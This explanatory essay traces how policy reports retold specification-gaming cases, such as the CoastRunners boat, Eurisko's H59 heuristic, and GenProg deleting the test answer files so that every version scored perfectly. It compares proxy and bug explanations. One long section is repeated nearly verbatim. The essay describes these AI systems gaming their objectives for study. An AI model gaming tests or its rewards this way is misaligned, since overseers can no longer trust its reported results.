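# How defense and policy reports retold examples of AI systems gaming their objectives

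## The boat that circled for points, and two ways to explain it

Specification gaming is behavior that meets an objective as written but misses what its designer wanted. For example, a student who copies homework answers can get the grade without learning the material. In machine learning, the term covers programs that earn a high score in a way their designers didn't intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. When a program learns from rewards, many researchers call the same behavior reward hacking.

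From 2018 on, think tanks and other advisers retold some of these cases to military and policy readers. Someone deciding whether to buy or field a learning system needs to know why a program misbehaved, since that bears on the next system. Researchers have offered two explanations, and both fit the most famous case, a racing boat that never finished its race.

### The experiment

The program driving the boat learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program, called an agent, takes an action, and a reward function returns a number. Training then makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. At first the agent does nothing sensible. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes agents that "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" while they learn to repeat whatever happened to earn reward.

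If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step of one attempt, or episode, then the quantity that training pushes up is the average of

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

over many episodes. A reward function is one kind of objective function, the general name for the mathematical score that training raises or lowers. A procedure that searches for whatever behavior scores best is an optimizer. The designer's intention enters this process only through the numbers. If the numbers leave something out, the optimizer has no other place to get it from.

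Universe was software that let an agent play games and use web pages as a person does, from the pixels on the screen, with a keyboard and mouse. Its first release included 1,000 Flash games, 100 of which had reward functions. With older Atari games, researchers could read signs of success directly from the game's memory. Flash games stored that information in too many different ways, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score off the screen and used the score as the reward. This shortcut was sensible, but it made the score a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

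CoastRunners, a boat race, was one of the games that OpenAI's researchers used for training through Universe. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the result in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published on December 21, 2016. Most people who play CoastRunners take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

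The agent ended up in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets again and again, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The game worked correctly. The targets gave points and reappeared on schedule, and the learning algorithm raised the score, which is all such an algorithm does. The boat's behavior therefore differs from a simulator exploit, in which a program takes advantage of an error or simplification in a simulated world. Here the mistake was the researchers' assumption that a high score meant a good race.

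OpenAI proposed several remedies besides designing reward functions carefully. Designers could have the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would head for the finish line. They could have people grade its episodes, and perhaps very little grading would have stopped the boat from circling. Or they could train the agent on many similar games, so that it learns a common-sense idea of what racing games are for. OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty might also treat it as minor in a setting where it is disastrous. These were research directions, and the post reports no trial of any of them on the boat.

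### The arithmetic of a loop

The post gives the 20 percent figure but no point values, so the ones here are invented. In this example, finishing the race earns 1,000 points and ends the episode, while one turn around the lagoon takes 5 seconds and earns 60 points, 20 for each target. In 300 seconds the boat completes 60 turns and collects 3,600 points. An agent that has tried both will settle on circling the lagoon, and it doesn't have to misunderstand the race to do so.

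The loop earns 12 points a second, so it overtakes the finishing bonus after about 83 seconds. Crossing the line also stops the boat from earning more, so finishing early forfeits the points it could have earned by circling. Circling for most of the episode and finishing at the very end beats circling throughout only if the line is less than 83 seconds away. Raising the bonus to 4,000 points would make finishing worth more than 300 seconds in the lagoon, but the boat would then score highest by circling first and crossing the line at the last moment.

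A clumsier agent playing the same game might keep missing its timing and need 25 seconds for each full set of targets. It would complete 12 sets in 300 seconds and earn 720 points. For this agent, finishing would be the better choice. An observer who watched only this agent would conclude that the reward function was fine.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), researchers at the AI company DeepMind, simplified the boat race further in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilding it as a small grid with a circular track. An agent earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and an episode lasted 100 steps. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earned exactly as many points as driving laps. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted net progress around the track. They trained two standard learning algorithms for a million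 steps each, and both reached high reward while moving back and forth instead of completing the race.

In CoastRunners, circling scored more points than racing. In the grid version by Leike and colleagues, it scored only as many, yet agents still circled. They built the loophole in on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often designers leave one by accident. It does show that the behavior doesn't depend on anything peculiar to CoastRunners or to one learning algorithm.

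### The proxy explanation

According to the proxy explanation, a system games its objective because it is optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. A strong enough search is likely to find some loophole, so the particular one it finds matters little.

Six months before the boat post, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had set out this explanation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined an agent that finds a bug in the code that computes its reward. "From the agent's point of view, this is not a bug", they wrote, but part of the environment, and using it is a strategy like any other. They traced reward hacking to several general causes, one of which is that an agent may see only part of its environment. A cleaning robot can't see a whole office, so its designers might base its reward on how few messes it sees, and it can then do well by closing its eyes.

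Another of their causes is Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A cleaning robot may use more bleach the more it cleans, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain. The correlation held only for the things robots did before anyone rewarded bleach use. The same probably goes for CoastRunners. Among people trying to win a race, a high score may well go with good racing, so no amount of data from them would have revealed that a boat could score highly by circling in the lagoon.

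Rewarding an agent only for finishing sometimes works, but often it leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the final goal is so hard to reach that an agent rewarded only for reaching it would almost never see a reward. Researchers therefore have a good reason to train on the game's score as a proxy. But in a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents camped in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, making no progress toward the goal, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

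The boat was not an isolated case. While preparing a larger collection of games, researchers at the same company found "numerous examples" of agents that farmed points instead of completing the mission, according to OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018). Characters in two of the games got stuck in endless loops. This is decent evidence that the boat's behavior was not a fluke, but it is weaker than it looks because all of these agents shared one design choice, a reward for increasing the game's score.

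Clark still held to the proxy explanation nine years later. In the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled Amodei's reaction to the boat: "It explains the safety problem". Clark then asked whether the boat differs at all from a language model whose training rewards something that merely correlates with being helpful, and answered that it does not. The argument depends entirely on the mechanism. A language model and a game-playing agent have little in common except an optimizer and a proxy, which are all the proxy explanation requires.

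### The bug explanation

The rival explanation is that each case is a particular design or coding fault that somebody can find and fix. This bug explanation fits the boat well when that case is considered on its own. OpenAI attributed the behavior to the layout of the targets. Dharna and colleagues ask whether the agent would have learned to circle forever on a slightly different layout, or on a track without a lagoon, and answer "Likely not." They conclude that a designer has to examine the reward function and the environment together, because points for items along a path are harmless unless the items reappear.

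The most careful engineering version comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions, including one for loopholes. Knox and colleagues dislike the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they think these unfairly blame an agent for correctly optimizing a flawed function. In a common loophole they describe, an agent moves in circles to collect reward for progress and never reaches its goal, much like the boat.

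In their check, a designer works out the total reward for a run that contains the bad behavior, then changes the run as little as possible to remove that behavior and works out the total again. If the run with the bad behavior scores higher, there is probably a loophole. With the invented figures above, the comparison is 3,600 against 1,000, which a designer could work out by hand before any training.

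Researchers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards along the way that make a hard task easier to learn. A 1999 result, which Leike and colleagues cite in discussing their grid, identifies a form of shaping that leaves the best behavior unchanged. In the simplest version, each position has a value, and the agent receives the difference in value whenever it moves. It gains reward by moving forward and loses the same amount by moving back, so circling earns nothing. The targets in the lagoon broke that rule, so on this view the boat's behavior came from a known error with a published fix.

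The pencil test needs a particular run to check, so somebody must first see the boat circling in the lagoon or imagine it. Knox and colleagues mostly start from bad behavior that has already appeared in training, and they concede that subtle loopholes are harder to find by watching. They also warn about the usual way of fixing rewards, which is to train, look, adjust and train again. A reward function tuned this way may suit the test conditions but have unknown effects elsewhere.

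Amodei and colleagues had anticipated the bug explanation, acknowledging that the cases might have little in common and that each might reflect one designer's lapse in competence. They thought it more fruitful to look for the general causes that make objectives hard to get right. They still expected careful testing and formal verification to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, but not all.

### Where the two part

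Both sides agree that the reward in CoastRunners was wrong and that the agent optimized it. The bug explanation better accounts for why the looping happened in this particular game and lagoon, while the proxy explanation better accounts for why the agent found the lagoon at all and why similar loops appeared in other games.

The two explanations differ on what should happen after the reward is fixed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on rewards learned from human feedback, says that improving the reward model can solve problems of this kind in principle, but calls whether this can be done in practice one of the biggest open questions. If the bug explanation is right, a given system should have fewer faults left as engineers fix them. The proxy explanation implies that the optimizer will keep searching after each fix and may find another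 way to exploit the reward, especially if the next optimizer is stronger. The boat example can't show which explanation is right, because the post doesn't describe a second run with a repaired reward.

The stock phrase for these cases, that the goal was badly specified, does little to settle which explanation is right. An engineer can take it to mean that a requirements document contains an error somebody should correct. A researcher who holds the proxy explanation takes it to describe a lasting problem, because people can rarely write down everything they want and an optimizer works on whatever they did write. The original post supports both readings. Its title calls reward functions "faulty," which suggests a defect that can be fixed, while its text says that designers often find it hard, or even impossible, to specify their wishes in full.

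Small changes in the telling can favor one explanation over the other, even among specialists. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the boat's agent received a shaping reward for hitting blocks along the track. In fact, the points were the game's own score, which the researchers who trained the agent had adopted without looking closely. The altered version suggests that somebody designed a hint badly, which is closer to the bug explanation, although Krakovna and colleagues lean toward the proxy explanation overall. Other errors don't change the apparent cause. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, which it was not, and Clark's speech replaces the three targets in the lagoon with a single high-score barrel in the middle of the course.

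### Four questions for a retelling

The phrase fits both explanations, so a reader has to look for other signs of which one the writer meant. The reader can find most of them by asking four questions.

| Question | Answer that fits the proxy explanation | Answer that fits the bug explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What cause does the writer name? | A stand-in for the real goal, under pressure from a search | A mistake in this reward function, game or simulator |
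| Does the writer mention the search for a higher score? | Yes, as the thing that finds the gap | Not necessarily; the fault is enough |
| What remedy does the writer offer? | New ways to convey what people want, and continued watching | Better specification, testing and correction |
| Does the writer expect a more capable system to do better or worse? | Worse, unless the objective improves too | Better, once someone has fixed the fault |

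The second question, how the boat came to behave this way, is easy to overlook. A writer can accurately report that the boat drove in circles because points were available in the lagoon, without explaining that training tried out enormous numbers of behaviors and kept those that scored well. A reader who never learns this will picture a machine that got confused, and will expect a better machine not to make the same mistake.

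The explanations differ most on the fourth question. Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly that when an objective is slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer wanted. The clumsy boat with its 720 points is an example. Amodei and colleagues likewise expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

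The boat post gives clear answers to only three of the four questions. It names both causes, describes an agent that puts reward above every other measure of success, and offers remedies. OpenAI did not predict whether a more capable agent would have raced properly or circled more efficiently, so a policy writer who worked from the post alone could retell it accurately and leave that question out.

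## Programs that exploited their simulators: what was a bug and what was not

CoastRunners worked as its makers intended, and only the choice of score was wrong. Security reports later borrowed other cases, in which a program scored well because of an error in somebody's software. Many of these come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them.

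The cases differ in what was at fault. In some, the simulator worked correctly but the score poorly measured what the researcher wanted. In one, human scorers misjudged what they saw. In the rest, the software had an error, or at least a property that nobody had foreseen.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Most programs in the collection came out of evolutionary algorithms, which work like animal breeding. The researcher starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, such as body plans for simulated creatures or settings for a neural network. A fitness function, which is another name for an objective function, scores each candidate. The algorithm copies the candidates with the highest scores, makes small random changes to the copies and scores the new generation. It repeats this process, sometimes for thousands of generations.

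A trick that gives a candidate more surviving offspring can spread whether or not the researcher would have wanted it. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates happens on a trick that leaves it two surviving offspring per generation, while the others average one. If its descendants keep doubling, there will be 1,024 of them after ten generations, more than the population can hold.

### Sound simulators with poor scores

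In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. On land, a creature's score was its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike crawling, but according to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to carry the fall further.

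A rough calculation shows why growing tall and falling over scored well. When a rigid pole of height h topples, its middle moves about h/2 to one side, which over ten seconds is an average speed of h/20 per second. Doubling the height doubles the score, and the creature needs no coordination, whereas a crawler scores almost nothing until it evolves a working gait.

The simulated gravity correctly made tall creatures fall over, but the score counted the fall as travel. Sims left the physics alone and gave each creature time to fall and settle before measuring its movement.

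Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to evolve creatures that jump. At first, each creature's score was the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that didn't move. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better, and Krcah found out why only by watching them. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

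The Tetris player was software that a programmer wrote to play old Nintendo games, not the product of an evolutionary algorithm. It derived its objective from a short recording of a person playing. It looked for values in the console's memory that tended to go up and counted further increases as progress. To choose its moves, it tried about 40 possible continuations in an emulator, committed to the best ten frames of play and then searched again.

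The software worked well on the opening levels of Super Mario Bros., the game the programmer had used to tune it. In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so the software stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

The emulator ran Tetris correctly. The fault was in the objective, which did not represent what a Tetris player is trying to do, and pausing the game only delayed defeat. The programmer also saw the software pause in Bubble Bobble, where it was a good tactic. The software waited about a thousand frames until its random search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. The programmer suggested that a paused game still looked like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

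Two stories about Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, are easy to confuse. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program invented and tested heuristics, or rules of thumb, in eight subjects. One subject was designing fleets for a science-fiction naval wargame, and Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. The rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries appeared in a different subject, the study of heuristics itself.

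Eurisko's fleets won by exploiting the rulebook. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first crew hit left 100 aboard and the ship could fight on as before. Lenat readily admitted that these were loopholes with little relevance to real naval design. But his goal was to win the tournament, so by the usual definition this was not specification gaming. It would have been specification gaming if a navy had asked for a fleet. The organizers later changed the rules, including by banning the repair of damaged ships, an ability that had made one of Eurisko's designs so useful.

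The other story concerns how Eurisko scored its own ideas. Each concept had a "Worth" of up to 1,000 and an entry naming its creator. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own* reports that, as Eurisko worked, these entries increasingly named a heuristic instead of Lenat. One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it was so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

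The score gave credit to the names on the list, and heuristics could write to the list, so nothing had malfunctioned. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. He eventually added a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not change. A security engineer might call the original flaw a missing access control, and I would not insist on distinguishing a poor score from a software error here.

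## Programs that exploited their simulators: what was a bug and what was not

CoastRunners worked as its makers intended, and the only mistake was the choice of score. Security reports later borrowed other cases in which a program scored well because of a software error. Many of these cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them.

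The cases differ in what was at fault. In some, the simulator worked correctly, but the score was a poor measure of what the researcher wanted. In one, the people doing the scoring misjudged what they saw. In the rest, the software had an error, or at least a property that nobody had foreseen.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Most programs in the collection came out of evolutionary algorithms, which work like animal breeding. The researcher starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. A candidate might be the body plan of a simulated creature or the settings of a neural network. A fitness function, another name for an objective function, scores each candidate. The algorithm copies the candidates with the highest scores, makes small random changes to the copies and scores the new generation. It repeats these steps, sometimes for thousands of generations.

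Suppose one candidate in a population of 1,000 happens on a trick that leaves it two surviving offspring per generation, while the others average one. If its descendants keep doubling, they will number 1,024 after ten generations, more than the population can hold. The trick spreads whether or not the researcher would have wanted it.

### Sound simulators with poor scores

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. On land, a creature's score was its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped they would use limbs or crawl like snakes, but according to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to carry the fall further.

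A rough calculation shows why growing tall and falling over scored well. The middle of a rigid pole of height h starts directly above its foot and ends up about h/2 to one side when the pole topples. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of h/20 per second. Doubling the height therefore doubles the score. Falling also needs no coordination, while a crawler scores almost nothing until it has evolved a working gait.

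The simulated gravity worked correctly, since tall things do fall over, but the score counted falling as travel. Sims left the physics unchanged and gave each creature time to fall and settle before scoring its movement.

Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to evolve creatures that jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but an occasional one was a motionless tower. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better, and Krcah found out why only by watching them. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

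The Tetris player was software for playing old Nintendo games, not the product of an evolutionary algorithm. It worked out its own objective from a short recording of a person playing. It looked for values in the console's memory that tended to go up and counted further increases as progress. To choose its moves, it tried about 40 possible continuations in an emulator, committed to the best ten frames of play and then searched again.

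The software did well on the opening levels of Super Mario Bros., the game the programmer had used to tune it. In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so the software stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

The emulator ran Tetris correctly. The fault lay in the objective, which did not represent what a Tetris player is trying to do, and pausing only put off defeat. The programmer also saw the software pause in Bubble Bobble, where pausing was a good tactic. The software waited about a thousand frames until its search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. The programmer suggested that a paused game still looked like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

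Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, is the source of two stories that are easily confused. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program invented and tested heuristics, or rules of thumb, in eight subjects. One subject was designing fleets for a science-fiction naval wargame, and Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Another was the study of heuristics itself, where Lenat places the rule that gained credit for other rules' discoveries.

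Eurisko's fleets won by exploiting the rulebook. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first crew hit left 100 aboard, so the ship fought on as before. Lenat admitted that these were loopholes with little bearing on real naval design. But his goal was to win the tournament, so by the usual definition this was not specification gaming. It would have been if a navy had asked for a fleet. The organizers changed the rules afterwards. Among other changes, they banned the repair of damaged ships, which one of Eurisko's designs had relied on.

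The credit-taking rule exploited the way Eurisko scored its own ideas. Every concept had a "Worth" of up to 1,000 and an entry naming its creator. As Eurisko worked, more and more of those entries named a heuristic instead of Lenat, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own*. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but at first couldn't see what was so good about it. Close monitoring showed that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared.

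Eurisko had run as programmed. Its score gave credit to the names on the list, and heuristics could write to the list. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard placed in it. He eventually added a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not change. A security engineer might call the original flaw a missing access control, so there is little difference here between a poor score and a software error.

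### A score that people supplied

OpenAI suggested having people grade the boat's behavior as one remedy, but people also graded the robot arm that only appeared to grasp. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgments of short video clips to train a simulated arm to grasp an object. The arm instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the judges. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming too.

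The judges' approval was a proxy objective, and it failed where a flat picture hid depth from them. The simulated physics was sound, and no programmer had written a bad formula. Training strengthened whatever movements won approval, so the arm could end up there without any concept of a judge. The researchers dealt with this illusion by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but people grading other tasks will have other blind spots.

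### Errors in the software

Sims's swimming creatures exploited a genuine error. A simulator moves time forward in small steps, and Sims first used Euler's method, the simplest way of doing so, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The errors are negligible for ordinary motion but not for fast motion. If a body part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies its energy by

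1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. Take an invented step of a hundredth of a second. A part that swings once every six seconds has an ω of about 1 and gains about 1 percent in energy over one second. A part that swings five times a second has an ω of about 30, and its energy grows more than 5,000-fold in the same time.

Sims's swimming creatures exploited an error in the simulator by twitching small body parts very quickly, which shot them through the water at impossible speeds. His jumping creatures exploited a different error, in the collision code, which threw them into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way. After Sims fixed these errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

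In a 1997 example, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Candidate programs scored well if they stopped the aircraft with little stress on the airframe, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

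Feldt found the result suspicious and looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. He found none, so he turned to the physics simulator. The winning candidates applied a force so large that the number didn't fit in the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress, and the candidates received a perfect score.

The tic-tac-toe program exploited errors in other people's software. In a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves with an exponential function, so it could easily specify squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited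 the match.

The tournament's rules counted a forfeit as a win, so the score was accurate. Whether the network did anything wrong depends on whether the students wanted a program that wins matches or one that plays the game well.

The case of the deleted answer files comes from GenProg, a tool that tries to repair faulty programs automatically. It evolves changes to a program and favors versions that pass more tests. In one set of experiments, versions scored higher the closer their output was to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found that they still didn't work. One version had deleted the text files, and with nothing to compare against, the test function gave every version a perfect score.

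Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but a test that gives full marks when its answer key is missing also has a coding error. They trace the episode to Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010), and all three are among the collection's co-authors. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only that the numbers were in order, so an empty list passed. Researchers dealt with these exploits by changing the score or forbidding certain actions, and eventually got working repairs. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe GenProg as proof that a program can generate useful patches for real bugs.

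It is harder to say whether box surfing was a bug. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, OpenAI rewarded hiders for staying out of the seekers' sight and seekers for keeping hiders in view. Hiders built forts out of boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rode the box to the fort. They could do this because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't standing on the ground.

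In OpenAI's hide-and-seek simulation, the seekers learned to "surf" by dragging a box while standing on it. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not foreseen this, and Bowen Baker of OpenAI told Inverse that it was probably the team's biggest surprise. Surfing exploits the simulator, because nobody could do it in the real world. But the seekers did find the hiders, which was their whole task, and the code had no obvious mistake. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* (2019) presents surfing as one of six strategies and counterstrategies that emerged in training. The hiders responded by learning to lock the boxes as well.

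### Why the bug is not the whole explanation

A bug becomes a winning strategy only if it can raise the score and a search tries enough behaviors to find some that exploit it, then keeps them. The bug explanation is right that a programmer could identify and repair the faulty line in the carrier simulator, but that line was there for every candidate and did not help those that braked with sensible forces. Sims's Euler error likewise gave slow swimmers almost no help.

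An evolutionary algorithm run by a team at the University of Freiburg found a bug in the old Atari game Q\*bert that had gone unnoticed through decades of play. After a certain sequence of moves, the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly, but the next level never started. Exploiting the bug raised the best recorded score for a program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of it.

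Suppose one behavior in a million triggers a certain bug. A tester who tries a thousand behaviors at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. A search that tries 100 million will trigger it about 100 times, and selection will then multiply any candidates that scored higher because of it.

Selection also explains why the bugs in these stories all helped the programs. An ordinary malfunction can just as well make a program worse. Evolving creatures presumably ran into plenty of errors that slowed them down, but those creatures left few offspring, and the stories leave them out. Feldt later used evolution deliberately to find software bugs, work that helped start the field of search-based software engineering. The method is useful only because the search finds errors that ordinary testing misses.

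The bugs still mattered. The perfect landings depended on the overflow, and the creatures swam properly after Sims's repairs. Repairs did not always solve the problem. William Punch used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring them with an energy model from physicists. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched their model, the search found a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

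Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's unchanging inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions, but organisms evolved that did the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

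### How researchers compiled the catalogs

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, for a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors. This makes the collection good evidence that the events happened, because the people who ran the experiments vouch for them.

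"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" is poor evidence of how often programs game their objectives. It includes a story only if someone was surprised by it, remembered it and submitted it, and the editors then chose it. Nobody submitted the runs in which the score worked as intended. Not every entry is about gaming, either. Only 11 of the 27 titled entries come under misspecified fitness functions or software and hardware bugs. The others describe legitimate solutions that went beyond what researchers expected, or results that resemble biology. In one legitimate solution, a six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground flipped over and walked on its elbows.

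Published accounts also undercount exploits, because researchers often treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it and publish only the final experiment. In the informed opinion of Lehman and colleagues, a gap between the intended and the actual score is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". They propose surveying practitioners to measure how common surprises are.

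The other main catalog is a public list that Victoria Krakovna maintains. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) set out to merge several scattered lists and include only examples that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Anyone can submit an example through an online form. Krakovna checks whether it fits the definition and sometimes shortens or clarifies the summary. One of the merged lists was the collection by Lehman and colleagues, so a case that appears in both catalogs should be counted only once. Krakovna's post also records that a burst of attention brought in new submissions, so growth in the list from one year to the next could reflect more gaming, more systems or just more readers.

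To measure how often systems game their objectives, researchers have to examine every result, including the unremarkable ones. Some program repair researchers have done roughly that. They ran four repair tools on a benchmark of faulty programs and checked the patches against formal specifications as well as tests. Under the conditions they studied, the tools were more likely to produce a spurious fix than a real one. This finding applies only to those tools and programs, and researchers can't calculate a comparable rate for simulated creatures or game-playing agents from either catalog.

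## First retellings in 2018: the goal was badly specified

The stories collected by Lehman and colleagues reached defense policy readers in Washington less than six months after the collection appeared. On June 19, 2018, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* by Scharre and Horowitz (2018), with a preface by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The primer explains reward hacking in a few sentences and illustrates it with five cases, all of which the researchers involved had already reported themselves.

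### What policymakers read

Scharre and Horowitz attribute the problem to a learning system whose "goal, or objective function, is improperly specified". Such a goal may leave out something important, so that the system does harm while pursuing it. Their example is a cleaning robot, imagined earlier by Amodei and colleagues, that knocks over a vase because nobody programmed it not to. They also mention a claim, qualified with "if true", that YouTube's recommendations pushed viewers toward extremist videos because those videos kept people watching.

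An improperly specified goal can also lead to reward hacking. Scharre and Horowitz use the term when a machine's behavior "technically meets its goal" but is not what the designer intended. They add that the system often seems to an onlooker to have found a loophole that satisfies the letter of the goal but not the intent.

This matches how researchers use the term, but the word "goal" is a weak spot because Scharre and Horowitz use it as another name for the objective function. In the boat race the objective function was the game's score, and nobody at OpenAI wanted a high score for its own sake. A newcomer who reads that the boat met its goal isn't given a word for the difference between what the researchers measured and what they wanted. Scharre and Horowitz convey the idea of a proxy objective only by quoting Lehman and colleagues, who wrote that it is often simpler for evolution "to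 exploit loopholes in the quantitative measure" than to achieve the desired outcome. That passage covers most of the proxy explanation, since it includes the search, the measure and the intention.

The quotation then compares evolution to lawyers who find subtle loopholes. The comparison can support either explanation. Legislators close loopholes one at a time, as engineers fix bugs, but loopholes can survive careful drafting, and better lawyers find more of them.

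Scharre and Horowitz introduce the quotation as coming from a "comprehensive survey from 50 AI researchers", and say that examples of reward hacking "abound". Lehman and colleagues had picked their favorites from anecdotes that researchers sent in. A policymaker could easily take "survey" to mean that somebody had measured how often reward hacking happens.

### Five cases in five sentences

Scharre and Horowitz give each case one sentence. The one about the boat is the clearest, because a reader could work out from it alone why the boat circled. They say that a reinforcement learning system looped through targets that kept renewing themselves, and that this earned more points than finishing the race could.

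In one 2018 retelling, the Tetris player learned to pause the game "so that it would never lose". The software's actual objective was to raise values in the console's memory, but this wording suggests that it was to avoid losing. Someone who knew only the short version might propose a ban on pausing. With that ban, the software would still have stacked pieces without ever completing a line, and it would have lost a good tactic in another game, Bubble Bobble.

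The sentence on simulated creatures merges Sims's creatures, which fell over, with Krcah's, which were supposed to jump. It describes their "clever ways of falling" but doesn't mention that the scoring rewarded falling.

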